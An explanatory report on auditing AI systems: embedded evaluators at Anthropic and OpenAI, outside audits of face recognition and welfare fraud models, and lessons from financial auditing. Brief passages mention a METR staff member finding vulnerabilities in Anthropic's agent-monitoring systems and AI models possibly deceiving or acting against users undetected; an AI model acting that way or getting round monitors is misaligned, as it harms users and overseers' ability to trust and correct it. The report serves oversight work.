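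The main argument for embedding evaluators is that many risks arise before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it uses it. An auditor who tests only the finished model can learn little about the company's earlier internal use or its procedures.

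On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for five things:

- Evaluators should be independent of the company, have full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.
- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
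- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. Companies should be able to redact only for a limited time and to protect specific interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- Evaluators should have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues even if they criticise the company.
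- Evaluators should have access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, except for sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

The signatories include staff of METR and Transluce, two organisations that do this kind of work, so the letter is partly a list of what evaluators want for themselves. It is still a useful standard because it was published before the companies announced their arrangements.

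#### Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it cannot publish all its safety information, partly because some is commercially sensitive or could help people with bad intentions. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access so that they can share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. METR's report three weeks later included its conclusions but not most of the best evidence.

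Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) drew attention to the company's power to require redactions. Both accounts are correct, but readers of only the first might expect more openness than the agreement provides. The November report is not a full test of the new arrangement, because METR had started work on it in August, two months before the announcement.

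#### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access for assessors. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that they get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". He calls the four credible and is glad that OpenAI let them in voluntarily, but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

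The table below compares the terms for METR at Anthropic with those for two of OpenAI's assessors. The redaction terms in the METR column are those of its November report.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, announced in October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and workspace | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and conversations with researchers | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many past transcripts |
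| Company's power over the report | Can redact any non-public information | Can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redaction of non-public information; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may say about limits | Whether the company redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and other limits affected the conclusions | What it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions |

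Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the team's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must also approve each team member, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are fair grounds for rejecting someone, though a company could use them to exclude a known critic.

Transluce has editorial control, with the serious restriction that it cannot publish results about internal-only models. It will examine at least one such model. If it finds that a released model is honest and an unreleased one is deceptive, it can tell the public only about the released one. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will read them, but the public will have to trust the committee to act.

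Apollo Research has more time and will publish two reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week. If the logs for that week are missing and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo Research can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot report what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it weakens interviews most when no records support them.

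Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the pilot's conditions and limitations an essential part of the agreement. Apollo Research has already used that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo Research, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. As a result, Apollo Research may be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect this. Without that right, it might have had to publish an inconclusive report that readers could mistake for a reassuring one.

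In its first assessment under the OpenAI agreements, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR would set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. This would give it more freedom than a fixed list of seven questions, although the assessment covers only one run.

Goodfire's role is closer to that of a technical adviser. Its researchers will study the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's staff make safety improvements, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be useful to OpenAI and even to the public, but counting it as an independent assessment would overstate the breadth of outside scrutiny.

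#### Who pays

Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR also refuses payment for its assessments but accepts free use of the companies' models. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, and experimental evidence from pollution auditing in India suggests that it matters who pays an auditor. But donated computing still leaves the company in control of something the evaluator needs. METR's analysis of the OpenAI transcripts cost $400,000 for six days, which few non-profits could easily have paid.

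An evaluator may also have other business with the company. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. The evaluators it names include the consultancy Accenture, which announced a multi-year commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions bar evaluators from having other significant commercial business with a frontier AI company. Accenture's staff may do careful work, but a critical report could cost their employer far more than the audit fee.

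An evaluator that refuses all money from the company is still not fully independent, because access itself is valuable. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels METR's past model evaluations by whether the developer was involved. The evaluations of GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were partnerships. METR evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, without their developers' involvement.

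### Whether closer access weakens independence

Some of METR's most critical findings came from work that required a company's help. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic supplied non-public material for the review, and METR judged that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic still gave METR employee-like access later that year. METR also reports that, in a separate exercise that an Anthropic employee initiated, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

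Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the overall factor might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An outside auditor with only the public version could not have noticed the difference.

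In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reviewer who had simply become friendly with the company would have been unlikely to publish the second conclusion.

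These examples show that a cooperating evaluator can criticise its host, but not how often evaluators hold back, because the public never sees the criticisms they decide not to make. METR's own admissions are the best evidence that some holding back occurs. METR is unusually open about its terms, so other evaluators may hold back as much or more without saying so.

Closer access also gives the company more control over the evidence. An auditor who sends 10,000 queries to a public chatbot can generally publish the questions, answers and calculations. An embedded evaluator may understand the system far better, but relies mostly on confidential material, which the company can redact. The evaluator's conclusions may therefore be more accurate but harder for outsiders to check. METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the clearest example so far.

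On balance, closer access seems worth having, because without it there would be no outside evidence on many questions. Nobody could have reconstructed the incident at OpenAI by querying its public models. But access and independence need separate protection, because more of one does not make up for a lack of the other. A company could give an evaluator every document it has and still require its press office to approve the report, or it could let the evaluator publish freely but share no useful information.

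The timing of contracts may matter as much as their content. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while negotiating the terms of the second assessment, which could put pressure on it to soften its findings. OpenAI could remove much of that pressure by committing to the second assessment before it reads the first report.

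## Audits carried out without the company's permission

When an auditor has no agreement with a company, the company cannot narrow the questions, withhold a fee or remove figures from the report, and the auditor has no renewal to worry about. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) defines third-party audits as those carried out without any contract with the organisation that built the system. Journalists, academics, campaign groups and the people a system affects can all carry them out. They gather evidence by testing public products, simulating users, collecting data from volunteers, or obtaining records through information requests and leaks.

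### Testing a public product

The simplest method is black-box testing. The auditor sends the product inputs with known right answers and compares its mistakes across groups of people.

The classic example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of software that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ offered in 2017. Each product labelled the face in a photograph as male or female. In two existing collections of test photographs, about 80 and 86 per cent of the people had lighter skin, so a product could score well overall and still do badly on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore tested the products on their own collection, built from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers judged sex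 from names, titles and appearance.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The table gives the error rates in per cent.

| Product | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned women, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
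| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 17.0 |
| Kairos | – | – | – | – | 22.5 |
| Amazon | – | – | – | – | 31.4 |

The overall error rates in 2017 were 6.3 to 12.1 per cent, so each company could have advertised an accuracy of roughly 90 per cent. To check whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the differences between groups, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits, which were of good quality and included many people of both skin groups. They found the same pattern. Microsoft's error rate on those portraits was 23.8 per cent for darker-skinned women and zero for everyone else.

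Buolamwini and Gebru could not find the cause, because the companies' documentation did not identify the training data. They suggested that darker skin might go together with facial shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training photographs, but only the companies could have checked this.

The researchers had sent the paper to the three companies in December 2017, about two months before it became public. All three released new versions within seven months of the audit, and the largest improvements were for darker-skinned women. IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates, which is fairly good evidence that it influenced them. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because nobody had tested their products in 2017 and they may have been improving too.

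IBM also published its own version of the test, counting only the results in which its software was more than 99 per cent confident. The error rate for darker-skinned women was about 3.5 per cent, compared with 17 per cent in the audit. If IBM had commissioned the audit and controlled the report, readers might have seen only the lower figure.

The improvements were narrow. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. IBM created another ethical problem when it tried to diversify its data by building a new collection of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

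### Simulated users and donated data

A fixed set of inputs is less useful for auditing a social network, which shows each user something different. An auditor can instead create accounts that differ in one respect, such as the user's stated sex, have them follow the same pages and click on the same things, and record what each account is shown. Hartmann and colleagues trace the word "audit" in this sense to government economists who tested for racial discrimination in housing.

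The auditor also needs pairs of identical accounts, because platforms vary what they show for reasons unrelated to the user. Suppose 10 per cent of the job advertisements differ between two identical accounts. If 12 per cent differ between a "male" account and a "female" one, sex may have made no difference. If 40 per cent differ, and the pattern holds over many pairs, sex probably affected which advertisements the platform showed.

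Audits that use scripted accounts can isolate the effect of a single trait, which is hard to do with real people. But a script that clicks on 50 videos a day may not resemble any actual user, so the auditor learns how the platform can behave but not how often it does. The platform may also detect and delete the accounts.

Donated data are better for finding out what people see. Volunteers install a browser extension that copies certain material from their screens and sends it to the researchers. NYU Local's *Facebook Demands Shutdown of NYU Research on Political Ads Targeting* describes one such tool, Ad Observer, from researchers at New York University (NYU). It copied the political advertisements that volunteers saw on Facebook into a public database called Ad Observatory. However, people who volunteer for a study of political advertising are unlikely to be typical. If few of them are over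 70, the researchers could miss a misleading advertisement aimed at pensioners. The data also do not show why the platform chose a particular person to see an advertisement, or which advertisements it rejected.

People in Europe can also use data protection law to request the data an organisation holds about them, and then share it. Some welfare recipients in Rotterdam did this for journalists and received their fraud-risk scores and the information used to calculate them. One man learned that his mental health problems had contributed to his score. A few such cases can show what information a system uses, but not how it treats people across a whole city.

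### Records from public bodies

The law also requires public bodies to answer requests for records, though they can refuse on various grounds. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, has used such laws across Europe to examine software that scores people on benefits for suspected fraud. Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023) describes the procedure. The reporters usually began by asking an agency's press office whether it used machine learning and what kinds of data went in. They then requested documents, code, the model and its training data. If an agency seemed unwilling, they asked for technical documents first, because in their experience such agencies stopped communicating once they realised someone wanted to audit them.

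Auditors can learn different things from each kind of record. A list of inputs shows whether the agency uses sex or a proxy for ethnicity. The source code shows what choices the developers made. With the model file, the trained program that calculates the scores, auditors can enter details of invented people and see what scores they get. To find out whom the system wrongly flagged, they need records of completed investigations.

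Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk. Each year it investigated about the top 1,000, sometimes with home visits. The city first released its code, a list of inputs and its own evaluations. From these, reporters could assess the data quality and overall accuracy, but they could not calculate anyone's score. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* called this a partial audit.

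Rotterdam refused for a year to release the model file, arguing that fraudsters could use it to avoid detection. The reporters replied that the most influential input was age, which nobody can change. The city agreed to hand over the file after the dispute reached an independent committee. It withheld the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts summarising them, but the file containing the charts turned out to include the underlying records, without names. After taking legal advice, the reporters kept the records under restricted access for their analysis and decided to delete them after publication.

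The auditors could now isolate the effect of sex by scoring two copies of the records, one with everyone changed to a man and the other with everyone changed to a woman. In the original data, women's average risk score was 0.01 higher than men's. When only sex changed, the difference was almost 0.02, so other characteristics had offset about half of the effect. In this test, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged as high-risk. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as fluent speakers were, which matters because language is a close stand-in for ethnicity.

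The other files helped explain why the model was unreliable. Being young raised a person's score more than anything else, but the training data included only 52 people under 27. A representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. The code contained a script to check whether the model singled out particular groups, but Rotterdam confirmed that it had never used the script.

The reporters could show that the model rated women as more suspicious than men, but not that it was wrong about women more often, because they never obtained the results of past investigations for the people in the data.

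### Agencies that answered and agencies that refused

Lighthouse Reports went on to examine models elsewhere. What it could test depended heavily on how the agency responded:

| Agency | What the reporters obtained | What they could test | What they could not test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Code, model file and evaluations; training data by accident | How each of 315 inputs affected the score | Wrongful suspicion by group |
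| Amsterdam | Code, documents and totals from tests that the city ran for them | Wrongful suspicion by group, before and after the city tried to correct it | Whether the totals were right |
| France's family benefits agency, CNAF | Full code for two retired models; redacted code for the current one | How the retired models scored different kinds of household | Wrongful suspicion by group |
| Sweden's Social Insurance Agency | Almost nothing from the agency; 6,129 past cases from its supervisory body | Wrongful suspicion by group in 2017 | Which inputs were responsible |

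Sweden has one of the world's oldest freedom-of-information laws, but its agency was by far the most secretive. Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* recounts three years of refusals and two court cases. As an experiment, the reporters requested figures the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it told them the figures were confidential.

Lighthouse Reports bypassed the Swedish benefits agency by asking its supervisory body for a set of cases that the body had used in a critical report in 2018. The cases were of parents who had claimed benefits while caring for sick children. Some were a random sample, and all included the outcome of the investigation. *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* found that among parents who had made no mistake in their claims, women were more than 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as men, and parents of foreign background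 were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as those of Swedish background.

The choice of measure matters here too. The model was right 1.2 times as often when it flagged parents of foreign background as when it flagged parents of Swedish background, so the agency could argue that its suspicions of the first group were better founded. That would not help an innocent parent whose payment was delayed. The agency's own fairness procedure was lenient enough to pass a model that selected nearly four times as many women as men.

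The agency did not dispute the analysis but said that being flagged was no disadvantage, because a human investigator made the final decision. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*, the country's data protection authority began an inspection in June 2025, and the agency stopped using the model during the inspection. The agency said it wanted to assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI rules. The authority then closed the case.

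In France, Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* calculated an average risk score of 0.33 for a family with a stable income and 0.66 for a person who worked and received disability benefits. A score of about 0.6 could trigger an investigation. The score also depended on when a person had last emailed the agency. An email within the past two months lowered it, and a gap of three to four months raised it. Anyone who knew this rule could lower their score by sending an email, which gives some support to the argument that publication helps fraudsters, but also gives reason to doubt that the input was sensible.

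Outsiders can sometimes obtain internal audits that were never meant for them. CNAF's director confirmed in 2023 that the agency had never audited its models for discrimination. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that a 2025 internal study acknowledged discriminatory effects. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained the study and used it in a lawsuit against the algorithm. By January 2026, 25 organisations had joined the lawsuit. That month, with the case still pending, CNAF released the code of its current model. British campaigners similarly used an information request to obtain a government department's internal assessment of a model that vetted benefit payments. The assessment had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

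Amsterdam released its code and documents at once. Privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, so the reporters designed tests, and the city ran them and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the model's first version wrongly flagged a larger share of applicants without Dutch citizenship than of Dutch citizens. The city adjusted the training data, and the gap shrank. But in a live pilot in 2023, the bias reversed, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The city shelved the model. The reporters saw no sign that the city had altered the totals, but they had to trust it, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

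These comparisons are better evidence of which agencies were open than of which had the fairest model. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) notes that, of the dozens of cities the newsroom contacted for its original investigation, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. As a result, Rotterdam became the main example of a discriminatory system. Even Rotterdam was only partly open, since it had suspended the model in 2021, before releasing it, and declined to share details of the replacement. Information laws gave the reporters a right to request material, but they learned most where officials eventually chose to help.

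### How companies can stop outside audits

Companies can close an auditor's accounts, enforce terms of service that ban automated data collection, threaten legal action, or withdraw the tools researchers use to collect data. Facebook did several of these things to the NYU team behind Ad Observer.

In October 2020, Facebook told the researchers to shut down the extension and delete the data they had collected, or face possible further action. They kept it running, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, apps and pages. Clark (2021), a product management director at Facebook, gave the company's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*. Clark wrote that the project collected data by unauthorised means, that the company had spent months trying to offer access in a way that protected privacy, and that it had acted in line with its privacy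 programme under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

*Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules* (Ingram, 2021) reports that the researchers answered that they took precautions to avoid collecting names, user numbers and lists of friends, and that thousands of people had volunteered to install the extension. Laura Edelson, one of the researchers, said Facebook was silencing them because their work often drew attention to its problems.

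Facebook's privacy concern had some basis. A volunteer can agree to share what is on their own screen, but cannot consent for a friend whose comment appears there. A platform that let anyone collect data in the name of research would also be easy to abuse. But these are reasons to inspect an extension and set conditions for its use rather than disable the researchers' accounts. The FTC soon rejected Facebook's legal argument, writing to Mark Zuckerberg that it was inaccurate to suggest that its order had required the action. The letter, quoted in Fortune (2021), added that the order did not stop Facebook from "creating exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest". *U.S. FTC says Facebook misused privacy decree to shut down ad research* reports that a Facebook spokesman had by then conceded that the order was not the reason for disabling the accounts. He said that it required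 the company to have privacy rules, and that the researchers had broken them.

Losing the accounts affected more than one project. In a post that Verdict reproduced, Edelson said the team had also used its access to study Facebook's apparent amplification of partisan misinformation. An auditor who depends on accounts on a platform can suddenly lose several years of work.

Researchers in the United States worried that breaking a website's terms might be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. EFF, a digital rights group, noted that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had weakened that interpretation of the law. A company can still cancel a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract, and the threat of a lawsuit may deter a university.

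A company can also hinder audits less conspicuously, by withdrawing a data tool. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Twitter became the most studied social network because it let researchers download its data freely, but it later closed that access. Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024. AI companies can hinder audits without intending to, because someone testing whether a chatbot will help to make a weapon has to send the kind of request that gets an ordinary customer banned.

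### Safe harbours and Article 40

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith and follow certain rules. Ideally it rules out both lawsuits and account bans. After the FTC's letter, a lawyer for the NYU researchers asked Facebook to add one to its terms of service.

Protection in the United States remains patchy. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research, but the policy does not bind companies, and a test for racial bias may not count as security research. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs schemes for reporting software flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith research on its own systems and to relax restrictive terms of service. Adoption is voluntary, however, and a company with something to hide is probably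 the least likely to sign up. A safe harbour also gives researchers no new data, so it would have protected the NYU team's extension but not shown the team how Facebook selected its advertisements.

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further. Article 40 obliges online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers data for studying systemic risks, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. Researchers who meet certain conditions can ask a platform directly for data that are already public. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The platform may ask for changes if the request would endanger its security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides. (The act separately requires platforms to pay for yearly audits.)

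Researchers could not use the route to internal data until 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. The European Commission has shown some willingness to enforce access to public data. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act would not have helped with most of the audits described here, because it does not cover a city's welfare model or an employer's hiring tool. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act gives researchers no equivalent right. They want lawmakers to add one, and to extend data access under the Digital Services Act to investigative journalists and non-governmental organisations. That seems sensible, because newsrooms have produced so much of the evidence.

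### What outsiders gain and give up

Lighthouse Reports gave Rotterdam three weeks to respond to its findings, but the city could not remove any of them. Lighthouse then published its materials and results so that anyone could check them. METR, by contrast, could not publish most of its best evidence from inside Anthropic.

Outside auditors are free of the organisation's control, but they cannot see what happens inside it. Buolamwini and Gebru never saw the training photographs, and the reporters in Sweden could not say which inputs led the model to suspect so many innocent women. The organisation's decisions are even harder to reconstruct. No number of test cases would have revealed that Rotterdam had a script for detecting bias and never ran it. However, an outside audit can publicly establish that a problem exists, which makes it harder for the organisation to exclude that problem from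 the scope when it next hires an auditor.

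## How financial, pollution and factory audits deal with the same dependence

Financial, pollution and factory auditors depend on the audited company much as AI auditors do. The company keeps the ledgers, runs the chimneys or employs the workers, and it often also chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. This arrangement is usual but not universal, since clothing brands often pay for audits of their suppliers' factories. These older fields have tried several remedies, and researchers have measured the effects of some.

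### A legal right to information

A financial auditor in the UK does not have to negotiate for access. According to *Directors' duties*, a guide from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, the auditor may see the company's books, accounts and vouchers at any time. The auditor may also require officers and employees to supply any information the auditor thinks necessary, except legally privileged material. The auditor therefore decides what to ask, whereas METR's investigators at OpenAI could ask only the seven questions in their agreement.

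The right also extends to former staff, so a company cannot put a witness out of the auditor's reach by dismissing that person. Osborne Clarke's *Business crime* (2016), a law firm's note on the rules, lists the people who must answer: officers and employees, anyone who holds the company's books, its UK subsidiaries and their staff, and anyone who was in one of these positions at the time the auditor is asking about.

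Under section 501 of the Companies Act 2006, anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives an auditor materially misleading information can go to prison for up to two years. Recklessness covers a manager who tells the auditor that the records are complete without caring whether they are. Someone who fails to answer the auditor without delay faces a fine of up to £1,000, unless a prompt answer was not reasonably practicable. The auditor can also ask a court to enforce the right to information.

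These penalties have proved hard to enforce. In 2011, the Japanese camera maker Olympus was found to have hidden losses for 13 years in a $1.7 billion fraud. UK prosecutors could not extradite the directors from Japan, so they charged Olympus and its British subsidiary, Gyrus, with misleading Gyrus's auditor. The courts ruled that the offence did not apply to the companies themselves, and the prosecutors dropped the case in 2015. In 2021, ICAEW complained in *Tougher action must be taken against those who mislead auditors* that no cases had succeeded, even after several scandals.

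American law forbids companies from pressuring their financial auditors as well as lying to them. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003), which implements part of the act, bars officers, directors and people acting under their direction from coercing, manipulating or misleading an auditor. The rule applies even to failed attempts, if those people knew or should have known that success could make the accounts materially misleading. The SEC's examples include offering the auditor a future job, threatening to cancel the audit contract because the auditor objects to the accounting, and trying to have a critical partner taken off the audit. Supplying information late can also break the rule.

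The rule protects only independent auditors. Some commenters on the draft wanted it to cover lies to internal auditors too, but the SEC replied that this was not the purpose of the law. A similar rule for AI would not cover lies to a company's own ethics team.

Near the end of a financial audit, the auditor asks management to sign a letter of written representations. Under International Standard on Auditing 580, management confirms that it has met its responsibility for the accounts and has given the auditor all relevant information and access. The letter makes withholding information riskier, because a finance director who never mentioned a lawsuit might call it an oversight, but could not do so as easily after signing a statement that the company had disclosed every lawsuit it knew of. The letter cannot replace other evidence, because a dishonest manager will sign it. If management refuses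 to give these basic confirmations, the auditor must issue a disclaimer of opinion.

### When the company withholds evidence

The IAASB, which writes the international auditing standards, sets out in *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* what an auditor must do when management blocks access. For example, if a retailer will not let its auditor count the stock in one warehouse, the auditor first asks management to change its mind. If management still refuses, the auditor tells the retailer's board and looks for other evidence, perhaps by tracing later sales from that warehouse. If this provides enough evidence, the refusal does not affect the audit opinion.

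If it does not, the auditor has to judge how much might be wrong. An error in the stock might be material, meaning large enough to matter to readers, but confined to one part of the accounts. The auditor then gives a qualified opinion, stating that the accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of the missing count. If the retailer also withholds its bank records, there could be errors throughout the accounts. The auditor must then withdraw, where this is practicable and legal, or issue a disclaimer of opinion. (An auditor who has enough evidence, and finds serious errors throughout, gives an adverse opinion instead.)

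The standard limits how far an auditor can soften a disclaimer. The report must explain why the auditor could not get the evidence, and must say that the auditor "was engaged to audit" the accounts, not that the auditor audited them. The auditor may not add a clean opinion on one part of the accounts, which the company could then quote on its own. Under the UK Companies Act, as reproduced in the legal database Better Regulation, an auditor who knowingly or recklessly leaves out a required statement that information was missing commits a crime, so the company and the auditor cannot lawfully agree to keep quiet about a refusal. For its Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, METR agreed to disclose only the redactions it considered highly relevant.

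An auditor who leaves a listed British company must also give a statement of reasons, which the company has to send to shareholders unless it challenges the statement in court. Such a statement or a disclaimer may alarm lenders and investors, so a company usually has a strong reason to produce the missing records.

### Wirecard and confirmation from third parties

Refusing access puts an auditor on guard, but the German payments company Wirecard appeared to cooperate. It reported about €1.9 billion in cash, roughly a quarter of its balance sheet, which trustees supposedly held for it in Asian bank accounts. Its auditor, EY, received paperwork for the money and approved the accounts year after year. In 2020 the Financial Times reported that for three years EY had relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and Wirecard instead of checking directly with the Singapore bank that was supposed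 to hold much of the cash.

Wirecard also hired KPMG, another large accounting firm, to investigate press reports of fraud. In April 2020, Wirecard told investors that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence. A few days later, KPMG reported that it had not received enough evidence to establish whether much of Wirecard's business with outside partners was real. Wirecard's statement was so misleading because it could be true even though KPMG had been unable to verify that business. In June, two Philippine banks said that documents showing the money in their accounts were false, and EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts. Wirecard filed for insolvency within days.

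Financial auditors seek confirmation from third parties to guard against this kind of deception. Under International Standard on Auditing 505, the auditor decides what to ask, sends the request to the bank or customer, and receives the answer directly. The company could forge the reply if it carried the letters, or invent the person replying if it supplied the contact details. The third party also has to be independent of the company and know the facts at first hand, so a trustee's confirmation was a poor substitute for the bank's.

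### How often financial audits fall short

Financial auditors often fail to collect enough evidence even with these rights. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a selection of their audits. It records a serious deficiency when the auditor lacked sufficient appropriate evidence for the opinion, which does not necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the latest rates for the six largest firms, which the PCAOB published in August 2026:

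| Firm | Deficient audits, 2023 inspections | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The PCAOB chooses most of these audits because they look risky, so the rates probably overstate how common deficiencies are. Smaller firms tend to do worse. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* puts the rate for all inspected firms at 39 per cent in 2024, down from 46 per cent in 2023. The rate is higher still for audits of brokerages. Inspectors found fault with 66 per cent of those they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

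The combined rate for the Big Four, the first four firms in the table, fell from 20 to 8 per cent in one year. EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the regulator has become more lenient. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent, and a fall this large would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can also challenge draft findings in private before the PCAOB publishes them.

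The article describes its explanation as speculative, because the law keeps most of the inspection process secret. Like readers of METR's report on Anthropic, readers of the inspection reports see the conclusions but little of the evidence.

### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

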